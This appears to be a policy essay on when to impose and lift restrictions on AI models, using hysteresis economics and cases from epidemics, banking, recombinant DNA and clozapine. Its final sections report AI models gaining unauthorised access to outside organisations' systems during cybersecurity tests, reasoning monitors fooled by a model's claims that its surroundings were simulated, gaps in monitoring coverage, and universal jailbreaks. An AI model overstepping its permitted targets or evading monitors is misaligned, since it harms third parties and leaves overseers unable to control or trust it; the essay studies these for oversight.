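Changing a restriction usually has costs. When a developer withdraws a model, its customers have to rebuild their products around another one, and they may have to do it again when the model comes back. The regulator has to hold a review each time. Costs that come from the change itself, rather than from the restriction continuing, do justify a gap between the two thresholds.

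In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) studied when a firm should enter and leave a market if each move has a one-off cost and the price of its product follows a random walk. If both costs were zero, the firm would operate whenever the price was above its variable cost, the cost of producing each unit. With one-off costs, it should enter only at a price above the variable cost plus the interest on the entry cost, and leave only at a price below the variable cost minus the interest on the exit cost. Between the entry price and the exit price, the firm should stay as it is, whether active or idle.

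The interest terms are the one-off costs expressed as yearly amounts, assuming the firm is certain never to reverse its decision. The correct trigger prices are further apart than these terms imply, because the price may move back after the firm has paid. An idle firm that enters now gives up the option to enter later.

In the AI case, the risk if lifted replaces the price, the restriction replaces the firm's operations, and the break-even point replaces the variable cost. Suppose the break-even point is 7, as before, and each change, in either direction, is as bad as two deaths. At 5% interest, two deaths are equivalent to 0.1 deaths a year, so a regulator who expected her decision to be permanent would impose the restriction at 7.1 and lift it at 6.9. But if the risk typically moves by 3 in a year, the best thresholds are about 10 for imposing the restriction and 4 for lifting it.

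At a risk of 8, a permanent restriction would already do more good than harm, but she should still wait because the risk may well fall by itself. *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) likewise finds that, for a quantity that tends to return to its average, postponing a permanent change can be better even when making it immediately would have a net benefit.

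#### Why small costs make wide gaps

In *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, Dixit (1991) explained why hysteresis matters even when the costs of reversing a decision are small. For a rough derivation, suppose that the risk follows a random walk whose yearly changes have a standard deviation of σ, that each change of status costs K, and that the gap between the two thresholds has width G and is centred on the break-even point.

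A wider gap means fewer changes. A random walk takes about G²/σ² years to cover a distance G, and the total time it spends inside the gap is proportional to G. Dividing this total time by the time per crossing shows that the number of changes is proportional to σ²/G, so their cost is proportional to σ²K/G.

A wider gap also means that the model has the wrong status for longer. The time spent inside the gap grows with G, and so does the average loss per year while the status is wrong, because the risk can be further from break-even. Together these losses grow with G². Once we work out the constants, the total cost is proportional to

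G²/24 + σ²K/G

This is smallest when G/12 = σ²K/G², which gives

G³ = 12σ²K

The gap therefore grows with the cube root of the cost. The table uses σ = 3 and a break-even point of 7.

| Cost of each change (K) | The same cost as time under restriction | Gap | U | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 months | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 13 days | 3 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.016 | 20 hours | 1.2 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.002 | 2.5 hours | 0.6 | 7.3 | 6.7 |

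The thresholds of 10 and 4 from the first section are right for someone who thinks that each change causes as much loss as three or four months of restriction. If the loss from each change is a thousand times smaller, the gap between the thresholds narrows only by a factor of ten. Near the break-even point, having the wrong status causes almost no loss, so it is worth waiting a while to avoid even a trivial loss from changing it.

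Many restrictions on AI models are adjustable rather than on or off. For instance, a developer can set a classifier's safety margin at any width, and may incur a fixed cost each time it retunes the system. Cohen and colleagues' model fits this case better because its loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal setting. The range within which the developer should leave the setting alone then grows with the fourth root of the fixed cost, so a sixteenfold increase in that cost only doubles the range.

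#### What the formula implies for a rule

Switching costs raise U above the break-even point and lower L below it. They are therefore a reason to tolerate some excess risk before imposing restrictions, which is the opposite of what most people who propose a gap want. A cautious regulator should lower the break-even point itself by giving more weight to harm, and then set U above and L below that new point.

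If imposing and lifting have different costs, only the sum of the costs matters in this approximation, and 12K becomes 6 times that sum. Making lifting harder therefore has the awkward side effect of raising the threshold for imposing, because a regulator who expects trouble lifting a restriction has good reason to hesitate before imposing it. Suppose a law requires long hearings before any restriction ends, which raises the cost of lifting from 2 to 14 while imposing still costs 2. The best gap widens from 6 to about 9.5, so L falls from 4 to about 2.2, but U also rises from 10 to about 11.8.

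The σ in the formula measures how much the estimate is likely to move, not how uncertain it is. A regulator who knows very little about a model's risk but expects to learn nothing more gains nothing by waiting, because her estimate will not change. Cohen and colleagues show that the range of inaction in their model is equivalent to a confidence interval, so the decision-maker changes her value only when a statistical test would reject the old one. When the data are poor, she should use a less demanding test, since a change she makes now is unlikely to be overturned soon.

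The cube-root formula assumes that risk follows a random walk, so it is only a guide to the rough size of the gap. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* warns that policy conclusions may be misleading if they rest on such simple assumptions about how the underlying quantity moves. The estimated risk of an AI model often jumps, as when someone publishes a universal jailbreak, and it may also have an obvious trend. If the risk is falling steadily as safeguards improve, the regulator has less reason to fear having to re-impose the restriction, and L can be closer to break-even.

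Firms seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that they wait until prices are well above long-run average cost before investing, and stay in business for long periods while losing money. The same inertia in a regulator isn't necessarily rational. The regulator may just be reluctant to admit a mistake, and the way to tell is to ask what would be lost by changing the restrictions.

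### Irreversible harm and irreversible costs

Some consequences remain after a decision has been reversed. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is the classic treatment of this problem and deals with the development of wild land. Flooding a valley for a dam can't be undone, but if the valley is left alone this year, it can still be flooded next year. If people will know more by then about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has additional value because they can use that knowledge. The OECD calls this quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

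Publishing a model's weights is a commitment of this kind. Take C = 1 and H = 99 again, over ten years, and suppose that after one year everyone will know whether the model is dangerous. A developer who ignores this compares an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p) from ten years of restriction with one of 990 × p from ten years of publication, and gets the same 1% threshold as before. But the developer could also wait for one year, at an expected loss of only 1 − p, and then decide with full knowledge. Publishing now is better than waiting only if 990p is less than 1 − p, or p is below about 0.1%, so the prospect of learning makes the threshold about ten times stricter. At a probability of 0.5%, for example, the expected loss is 4.95 from publishing now and 0.995 from waiting.

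The size of this effect depends on where the information comes from. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Laboratory tests can provide information about a model while it is still restricted, but evidence of how people misuse it in practice mostly requires releasing it first. If the developer would learn nothing from the year of waiting, the threshold goes back to 1%.

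#### The same argument against restricting

Restrictions can also have irreversible costs, which favour delaying the restrictions. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, compares the two effects for pollution policies. In his example, society can pay an unrecoverable $2 billion to prevent 300,000 tons of a pollutant from being emitted each year. Each ton now does $20 of damage a year, but this amount changes unpredictably, with a volatility of 20% a year.

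Pindyck's rule is to act only once the damage reaches $32, twice the $16 at which an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would favour acting. At $20, acting at once would bring a net benefit of $0.5 billion, but the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion, so society should wait. The rule multiplies the ordinary threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ depends on the discount rate and on the volatility and trend of the damage, and equals 2 here. If the volatility were 40%, the threshold would be about $60.

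In a second model, Pindyck treats the amount of pollution as the uncertain quantity. If 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally each year, society should act when the stock reaches about 13 million tons. If none of it ever disappears, society should act at 6.7 million tons. Irreversible harm thus calls for earlier action, though some of the difference arises because longer-lasting pollution does more total damage.

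Whether uncertainty should make a regulator quicker or slower to act depends on whether acting or waiting is harder to reverse. Pindyck describes an earlier finding by Charles Kolstad that faster learning calls for lower initial emissions if the policy has no sunk costs, but that uncertainty can favour either higher or lower initial emissions if some costs are sunk. Pindyck's own result, that uncertainty always favours delay, assumes that all the policy's costs are sunk, which he concedes may be extreme.

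The harm from most restrictions on AI models ends when they are lifted. When a developer switches off a classifier, for example, it stops wrongly blocking questions the same day. Pindyck's argument is stronger against withdrawing a model, which may drive customers away for good, or pausing a training run, which loses months that nobody can recover. It is strongest against deleting the weights. If re-imposing a restriction would cause such a lasting loss again, that is also a reason to be slow to lift it.

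#### A gap that comes from harm already done

The harm from a hosted model, which people can use only through the developer's servers, is partly reversible. If the model causes harm, the developer can close access to prevent more. But users keep the answers they have already received, so the restriction achieves less when it is reimposed.

This produces a gap even if switching is free. Suppose a model has been open to everyone for a year, and half the people who would misuse it already have what they need. Restricting it now prevents only half of H, so the threshold for imposing is 1 ÷ (1 + 49.5), or about 2%. If the same model had been restricted from the start, lifting the restriction would expose the public to all of H, so the threshold for lifting would be 1%. Between 1% and 2%, the regulator should keep whichever policy is already in place.

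The arithmetic is right, but a regulator who openly follows it gives developers an incentive to release models first and contest restrictions afterwards, because a released model faces the more lenient threshold. She may do better to announce that models released without the required review will still face the 1% threshold. She would then sometimes restrict a model when doing so was no longer worthwhile for that model alone, in order to discourage later developers from skipping review.

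### When the gap should be zero or reversed

A rule needs no gap if changing the restriction takes practically no money or effort, neither decision has lasting effects, and the regulator bases decisions on all the evidence so far instead of the latest reading. A filter on a narrow group of questions nearly meets these conditions if the developer can turn it on and off from a central console. The cube-root relationship still justifies a small gap in this case, but the benefit may be too small to be worth adding a second threshold. A gap is also useless if nothing is likely to change the estimate, since the model is then unlikely to cross either threshold.

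Some restrictions have no useful L. If lifting a restriction costs more than society could ever gain from it, the restriction should stay on permanently, which is one of the cases in *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process*. The protections on Claude Opus 4 may have been in this position once newer models replaced it.

It can also be right to lift a restriction earlier than a gap between the thresholds would allow. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) analyses a firm that pays for a research project whose success is unpredictable. Like Dixit's firm, it should hesitate before starting. But it may be right to abandon the project sooner than a simple profit calculation would suggest, whereas Dixit's firm holds on for longer. The case for delaying a decision therefore doesn't always extend to reversing it.

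The strongest argument for lifting early is that a restricted model produces little evidence about its own safety. Suppose that one month of open access would show whether the model is dangerous, and that any harm would stop when the month ended. With C = 1 and H = 99, the trial has an expected loss of 99p ÷ 12, or 8.25p, while keeping the restriction for ten years has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p). The trial has the lower expected loss as long as p is below 55%, compared with a threshold of 1% when open access would provide no new evidence.

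These assumptions strongly favor the trial. One month may be enough time for an irreversible disaster, and a month without incident may be little evidence of safety if attacks take years to prepare. A trial with a small number of vetted users might provide much of the same information at far less risk. Still, the example shows that a rule that allows lifting only below L can keep a safe model restricted indefinitely, because nobody gathers the evidence that would lower the estimate.

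It also shows how the thresholds can be reversed. After years of open use there is little left to learn about a model, so a 5% chance that it is dangerous may be enough to restrict it, while the same chance may justify opening a restricted model for a month. A fixed rule can't put L above U, so the regulator has to write the early lifting as a trial, with an end date and a ban on repeating it without new evidence.

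## Two-threshold rules in public health, banking, medicine and biology

### Epidemic restrictions with an on and an off trigger

In March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London tested a rule with an upper and a lower threshold by simulating two years of COVID-19 in Great Britain without a vaccine (*Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*). Social distancing and the closure of schools and universities began when new intensive-care cases passed an "on" trigger of between 60 and 400 a week. These measures ended when the weekly count fell to an "off" trigger, set at 25%, 50% or 75% of the "on" trigger. People with symptoms and their households had to stay at home regardless of the count.

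The table gives the results for all these measures combined, assuming each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others. With no measures, the model predicted 510,000 deaths.

| On trigger (cases a week) | Deaths, off at 25% | Deaths, off at 50% | Deaths, off at 75% | Time under restriction, off at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 15,000 | 16,000 | 77% |
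| 200 | 24,000 | 27,000 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 300 | 34,000 | 37,000 | 39,000 | 74% |
| 400 | 39,000 | 46,000 | 51,000 | 71% |

Ferguson and colleagues found that lowering the off trigger from 75% to 25% of the on trigger cut deaths by 13% to 24%. Each period of restriction became longer, but the share of time under restriction stayed the same.

It may seem odd that a stricter condition for lifting costs no extra time under restriction. A simplified calculation explains it. Suppose that cases fall at a constant rate d under restrictions and grow at a constant rate g without them. Each restricted period then lasts ln(U/L)/d and each open period lasts ln(U/L)/g, so the share of time under restriction is

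g / (g + d)

which doesn't depend on U or L. If U is 100, lowering L from 50 to 25 doubles the length of both kinds of period. The average weekly count is (U − L)/ln(U/L), which falls from 72 to 54, so fewer people die. The simulated deaths fell by less than this, probably in part because intensive-care cases keep rising for two or three weeks after restrictions begin.

The on trigger mattered much more. Raising it from 60 to 400 more than quadrupled deaths but cut the share of time under restriction by only seven percentage points.

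Britain went into lockdown a week after the report, but the government did not adopt numerical triggers of this kind. Austin, Texas, did adopt them. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) describes an initial rule for the city with two states, lockdown and open. Austin would lock down when the seven-day average of daily hospital admissions rose above 80 (215 from October 2020). It would reopen only when the average was back below the same number and COVID-19 patients filled less than 60% of the beds available for them. The bed condition made a lockdown harder to lift than to impose, even though the admissions threshold was the same for both. In the simulations, this rule led to 135 days of lockdown and about 2,900 deaths, compared with 555 days and 81 deaths if the lockdown never ended.

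From May 2020, Austin used the same thresholds to tighten and relax its COVID-19 restrictions. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes four stages, with boundaries at 10, 20 and 120 hospital admissions a day. The city tightened restrictions when the average rose above a boundary and relaxed them when it fell below, but it had to stay in each stage for at least two weeks. Yang and colleagues chose the boundaries to keep strict measures as short as possible while leaving at most a 5% chance of running out of intensive-care beds. They then compared their rule with others in simulations of the following year.

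| Rule | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's four stages | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, optimised in the same way | 65 | 1.7% |
| French thresholds | 39 | 38% |
| Thresholds proposed at Harvard | 42 | 0% |

The French rule did badly because it relied on intensive-care occupancy, which rises late. Austin also spent seven fewer weeks in its strictest stage because it had milder stages to fall back on.

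In October 2020 Austin's hospitals lowered their estimate of available intensive-care beds from 331 to 200, so the city needed lower triggers. It delayed announcing them until admissions began to rise, because it feared an unexplained change would reduce public trust. Austin entered the strictest stage on 23 December, and intensive-care use peaked just below 200 beds on 12 January. The city relaxed by one stage on 9 February and by another on 13 March. By late March its county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole, though the alert system was only one of many differences between them.

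A rule for AI models could use a minimum stay instead of a gap between thresholds, since a minimum stay also prevents rapid switching and is easier to explain. But it should apply only to restricted models. Austin's minimum stay applied to every stage, and a regulator who had just lifted a restriction would not want to wait two weeks before putting it back.

Austin could count hospital admissions every day, and if it reopened too early, admissions would rise within weeks and the city could close again. Like the thermostat, these rules lift a restriction because it has worked. A count of AI-assisted biological attacks could not guide the decision in the same way, because it would probably be zero with or without the restriction, and the first attack could be the disaster itself.

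### Bank capital: slow to impose, quick to lift

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks must build up in good times so that regulators can lower the requirement in bad ones. Capital here means shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the international Basel rules, regulators announce an increase up to a year before banks have to meet it, but a cut can take effect immediately.

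Regulators usually use the ratio of credit to GDP as a guide for raising the buffer. The buffer starts when this ratio is two percentage points above its long-run trend and reaches its normal maximum, 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, when the ratio is ten points above. Regulators rely more on judgement when they release the buffer, because credit can stay high relative to GDP long after a crisis has begun.

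Banks can meet a higher capital requirement by keeping profits, selling new shares or lending less. With a year's notice they can do the first two, but with a week's notice they would have to cut lending. In a crisis, losses reduce banks' capital and they may stop lending to stay above the requirement, so the regulator has to lower it first. The National Bank of Belgium (2020) gave this reason for releasing its whole buffer on 10 March 2020, saying that an early release frees capital to absorb loan losses.

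Other countries followed within days. Norway cut its buffer from 2.5% to 1.0% on 13 March (Finanstilsynet, *Countercyclical capital buffer reduced*, 2020), and Hong Kong cut its own from 2.0% to 1.0% three days later (Hong Kong Monetary Authority, *Monetary Authority announces countercyclical capital buffer for Hong Kong*). The Central Bank of Ireland (2020) confirmed a cut to zero on 1 April "with immediate effect". It estimated that this would free over €1 billion of capital, enough to support about €13 billion of lending, according to INGSA's *Reduced capital buffer for banks* (2020). The ECB (2020) estimated that all such national measures in the euro area freed more than €20 billion of capital. Banks may have lent less than the freed capital allowed.

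Restoring the buffer takes much longer. In June 2020 Denmark's Systemic Risk Council (2020) did not expect to recommend an increase before 2021. With the usual twelve months' notice, Danish banks would have no buffer to meet until 2022 at the earliest.

A capital requirement restricts banks, so this rule imposes a restriction slowly and lifts it quickly, the opposite of what most people want for AI. The speeds differ because releasing the buffer late can deepen a recession, whereas restricting a dangerous model late can allow an irreversible attack. Advance notice still makes sense for safeguards that take months to build, such as classifiers. It wouldn't have helped with Astra, which OpenAI released four weeks after first suspecting that it had Critical capability.

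An AI regulator could also copy the Belgian central bank's earlier promise to relax its capital buffer requirement in a severe shock, for example by announcing that vetted defenders would get access to a restricted model during a major cyberattack. But relaxing the buffer requirement helps in a crisis because banks can then use the capital they have accumulated. Restricting a model doesn't build up a similar reserve, so there is no general reason to lift AI restrictions in an emergency.

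### Recombinant DNA: restricting on conjecture

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Nobody had been harmed, but the signatories were worried because the usual host, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut, and they could not say whether altered bacteria would spread there.

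About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment, while continuing to postpone the most dangerous ones. They had little new evidence about the risk. The change was possible mainly because of the prospect of better containment, including weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed the restrictions.

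The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities, and three levels of biological containment, based on how weak the bacteria were. They also banned some experiments. They bound researchers with NIH funding, but not private companies. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the guidelines were far too weak, because nobody can recall a new form of life once it has escaped. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk work at Harvard and MIT for several months.

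The case for relaxing the guidelines rested on K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments, which had lived in laboratories for decades. In June 1977 specialists in gut bacteria and infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into a bacterium that could cause an epidemic. Roy Curtiss, who had developed a weakened strain for the guidelines and had favoured strict controls, came to a similar view. In December 1978 the government lowered the containment levels for many experiments and exempted others. Environmental groups objected, and the health secretary, Joseph Califano, required the NIH's advisory committee to add more members from outside the field.

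The most direct test was published only after this revision. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli*. They worked at the highest level of containment and reported in March 1979 that the live bacteria did not infect mice that ate them or were injected with them. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon replied in *Nature* that the experiments had not covered all the ways such DNA might cause infection. In January 1980 the NIH moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level of containment.

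None of these decisions used a numerical threshold, but the burden of proof was higher for lifting restrictions than for imposing them. A plausible fear was enough to begin the moratorium, and the first large relaxation came four and a half years later, after experts had reviewed what was known about K-12.

Two features of the NIH's approach would suit AI models. The NIH produced evidence for lifting restrictions by doing a feared experiment under its strictest ones, and it relaxed the rules first for the organism that scientists understood best. But K-12 changed little from year to year, so thousands of laboratories could rely on the same findings, whereas evidence about one AI model may be of little use in judging its successor. The scientists were also worried mainly about accidents. They found that bacteria were unlikely to become dangerous by chance, but a similar finding about an AI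 model would not protect against people who are trying to make it dangerous.

### Clozapine: lifting a restriction when the hazard has not changed

Clozapine is the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for schizophrenia that does not respond to other drugs. In the trial that led to its approval, 30% of patients who took it responded, compared with 4% of those who took an older drug. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a sometimes fatal shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it therefore required weekly blood tests and let pharmacies supply only registered patients whose tests were on record.

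Each patient's treatment had thresholds too. If the count of these cells fell below 1,500 per cubic millimetre, the doctor had to interrupt treatment and keep monitoring. If it fell below 1,000, the doctor had to stop treatment permanently, and a national list kept the patient from getting the drug again. This second rule had a threshold for imposing the restriction (U) but none for lifting it (L). The FDA abolished the list in 2015 and allowed doctors to continue treatment at lower counts.

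*Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products*, by Farchione and her FDA colleagues (2024), sets out the evidence on the risk. The only study of patients without regular blood tests, from Finland in 1977, found 16 cases, seven of them fatal. It put the risk at about 2.6 cases per 100 patient-years in the first six months, or 1.3% of patients over that period. In studies with monitoring, between 0.4% and 1.3% of patients developed the condition within a year, and at most 6% of those cases were fatal. Multiplying the rate of cases by the share that were fatal gives a risk of death of nearly 0.6% in six months without monitoring, and less than 0.1% in a year with it. The estimate without monitoring is based on very few patients, and treatment for infections has improved since 1977, so monitoring may not account for the whole difference.

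#### Did the programme keep patients from treatment?

In 2023 about 148,000 Americans received clozapine as outpatients. Between 814,000 and 1.2 million had the kind of schizophrenia it treats, so at most 18% of them were getting it. The programme can't explain the whole gap, because clozapine has other serious side effects and patients would need blood tests anyway.

More direct evidence comes from a survey of physicians, in which 60% agreed that the requirements had often delayed treatment and 71% called them burdensome for most patients. Only 196 of the 750 physicians replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so. Most respondents (77%) still agreed that the blood tests themselves were clinically necessary.

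The FDA also had trouble measuring how many patients lost access. Its briefing document first estimated that full enforcement could have withheld or delayed treatment for over 45,000 patients a year. In a correction, the FDA (2024) replaced this estimate with 64,208, the number of patients who had obtained clozapine through exceptions to the rules. That figure measures reliance on the exceptions, not how many patients went without the drug.

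The strongest evidence may be that the FDA never fully enforced the programme. In 2015 it merged six manufacturers' registries into one, and technical problems soon forced it to let pharmacies supply clozapine without the required checks. The next year the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would not get their drug if pharmacies had to see a current blood test in the system. The FDA never enforced that requirement under the merged programme. After a second failed relaunch, in November 2021, it stopped enforcing the other main checks.

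#### Thirty-six years from start to finish

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Weekly tests for as long as the patient takes clozapine |
| 1998 | Tests every two weeks after the first six months |
| 2005 | Monthly tests after the first year |
| November 2021 | Pharmacies may supply clozapine without checking the registry |
| November 2024 | Advisers vote against the programme's requirements |
| February 2025 | The FDA no longer expects anyone to take part |
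| June 2025 | The programme formally ends |

The advisers voted 14 to 1 that recording and checking test results through the programme was unnecessary for safe use, and by the same margin that its training was unnecessary. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) record that the dissenter in the first vote saw a role for requirements during the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest. Most members were confident that doctors would keep testing without being required to. Others were not worried that some patients might go untested, because ending the requirements would remove a possible barrier to treatment. Three months later, the agency stopped expecting doctors, pharmacies and patients to participate in the programme, according to FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025).

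The FDA (2025) removed the compulsory registration and reporting for clozapine, although it found that the drug's risk was much the same as in 1989. It also found that doctors now understood the risk better, and that monitoring was common but incomplete. In two studies of insurance records, about 20% of patients had no blood test in the first six months, and in one of the studies the typical patient had about half the recommended number. The FDA kept the warning on the label and the recommended schedule of tests.

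The same distinction would help an AI regulator. A developer might keep a classifier running after the regulator stops requiring proof of every check. The regulator could estimate the risk of lifting that requirement by studying periods when nobody enforced it. The FDA had such periods but still couldn't work out how much the programme had contributed to safety.

Doctors have their own reason to keep testing, because they don't want their patients to die. A developer whose classifier annoys paying customers has a reason to switch it off, and the people harmed by an attack would mostly be strangers who never agreed to the risk. The FDA could also draw on 20 years of patient records about one unchanging drug, whereas few people would still want to use an AI model by the time a regulator had collected comparable evidence about it.

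## Gathering the evidence for lifting

The FDA could compare patients who had regular blood tests with some who did not. An AI regulator usually cannot make this kind of comparison, because it sees the model only under restriction. If a year passes without an attack, the restriction may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent.

A quiet year would be likely even without the restriction. In the invented example, opening the model to everyone at the start would have caused an average of 10 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.03 extra attacks a year, leaving a 97% chance of none in the first year. The regulator would have to see no attacks from the open model for 100 years before she could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.03.

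A clean record is also good evidence only if someone would have noticed an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity. It had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. The search left out some relevant transcripts and so missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

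Records of blocked attempts are more useful than records of harm. If classifiers blocked forty serious requests for help with a weapon, the regulator knows that people are trying, and experts can judge what each person would have gained from an answer. A low count of attempts is weaker evidence, because people who want to misuse a model have little reason to try one they know is closed to them.

### Four grounds for lifting

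A restriction can end because the risk of lifting it has fallen or because that risk was never as high as the regulator thought. The evidence she needs depends on which link in the chain has changed.

| Ground for lifting | What has fallen | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards have improved | f, the chance that they fail | New attacks on the safeguards that will stay in place |
| Defences outside the model have improved | H, the harm done, or the attacker's chance of success | A count of the people or systems that the defence now protects |
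| The capability is available elsewhere | Δp, measured against today's alternatives | The same tests on this model and on the best alternative |
| The first estimate was too high | Only the estimate | Better tests, and an explanation of the first error |

Testing improved safeguards starts with the attacks that worked before. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI fixed some of them in the product, retrained some classifiers, and tested its monitoring against the universal jailbreaks the institute had found. Passing such a test shows only that the developer has dealt with known attacks, so the regulator also needs people to look for new ones.

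Safeguards should be tested on the model they are meant to guard. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the July incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident. They would have missed it because they accepted Claude Mythos 5's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. A test with harmless sample text would not have revealed this weakness.

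The regulator has to find out how far defences outside the model have spread. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew that the flaw was a security problem, but no new version came out at the time. Anyone who counted fixes in the source code would have wrongly thought that users were safe.

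The invented example has the same weakness. Its estimate of 3 deaths a year assumed that a new treatment had cut the deaths from an attack from 1,000 to 500. If only 60% of hospitals stock the treatment, and victims are spread evenly among hospitals, an attack would kill 700 people. The risk if the restriction is lifted is then 4.2 deaths a year, just above the lifting threshold of 4, so the restriction stays.

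An argument from availability must compare the restricted model with an alternative that attackers can actually get. Suppose an attacker succeeds 0.2% of the time with ordinary tools, 1.2% with the restricted model and 1.0% with a rival model whose weights anyone can download. Δp is 0.01 relative to ordinary tools but only 0.002 relative to the rival, so the original estimate of 30 deaths a year falls to 6, which is still above L. Testers should give both models the same tasks, tools and time, and leave the rival's safeguards on if an attacker would face them too. A rival available only through its developer's servers is a weaker reason for lifting than one with published weights, because the developer may later restrict it.

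This reason for lifting restrictions can also become circular. If two developers hold back similar models and each may release once the other has, then as soon as one releases anyway, both are permitted to. The fixed baselines in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies rule this out.

A regulator may lift a restriction because her first estimate of a model's danger was too high, even if nothing in the world has changed. If she restricts models with high readings, she will restrict some whose readings were high by luck. Those models will tend to score lower when she tests them again, even if the second test is no better than the first. She should therefore combine the two readings instead of discarding the first, unless she can identify what was wrong with the first test.

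Better evidence can also raise the estimate. In July Anthropic called its three incidents closer to operational failures, partly because the models had kept saying their targets were simulated. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also said it should not have used what a model wrote to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

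### What a clean record can establish

Suppose that testers attack a safeguard n times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%, which is approximately

p = 3/n

A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 clean trials. Each failure adds to the number needed.

| Failures in n trials | 95% upper bound | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
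|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

The invented example needs a much looser bound. With H at 500 deaths, the risk falls below 4 once f is below 0.08, and 36 trials without a failure would be enough to show that. But the classifiers in the example have a true failure rate of 6%, so their chance of passing all 36 trials is about one in nine. If testers see the expected 6% of failures, they need about 600 trials to bring the upper bound below 8%. A developer who wants to end a restriction quickly should therefore aim for safeguards with a failure rate well below the limit, because showing that they meet it then takes far less testing.

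In these formulas, a trial is one complete attempt by an attacker, which may include many requests. If a classifier fails on one request in 10,000, an attacker who can send 1,000 different requests has a nearly 10% chance of getting through. The trials also have to be independent. Testers might make 30,000 prompts by rewording each of 300 attacks 100 times. If all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the testers have run only 300 trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%.

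Restarting the count after each failure also makes it easier to pass by chance. A safeguard that is just at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test. If the developer makes a useless repair after each failure and tries again, the chance of passing at least once in ten tests is 40%. The regulator should ask for the results of every test, including those before the last repair.

Running more trials does not cover situations that the testers left out. Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the July incidents. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that both gave the model mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real and could not be solved without going beyond the permitted targets.

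#### Why monitoring is not enough

Monitoring real use avoids the artificial conditions of tests, but serious attempts at misuse are rare. If one session in a million is a serious attempt, the regulator has to wait for 300 million sessions to see 300 of them. If the safeguards stop all 300, she can put the failure rate below 1%. To put it below 1 in 10,000, she would need 30 billion sessions.

Developers can at least search on this scale. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts began with an automated scan for signs of internet access, which picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude never reviewed any transcripts the scan wrongly passed over, so the clean result depends on how good the scan was. Monitoring also may not cover all the traffic. METR estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according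 to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

Large samples of ordinary work have the same limitation. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and the model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a simulation is good for estimating how often a model misbehaves unprompted when its users are honest, but it provides little evidence about determined attackers.

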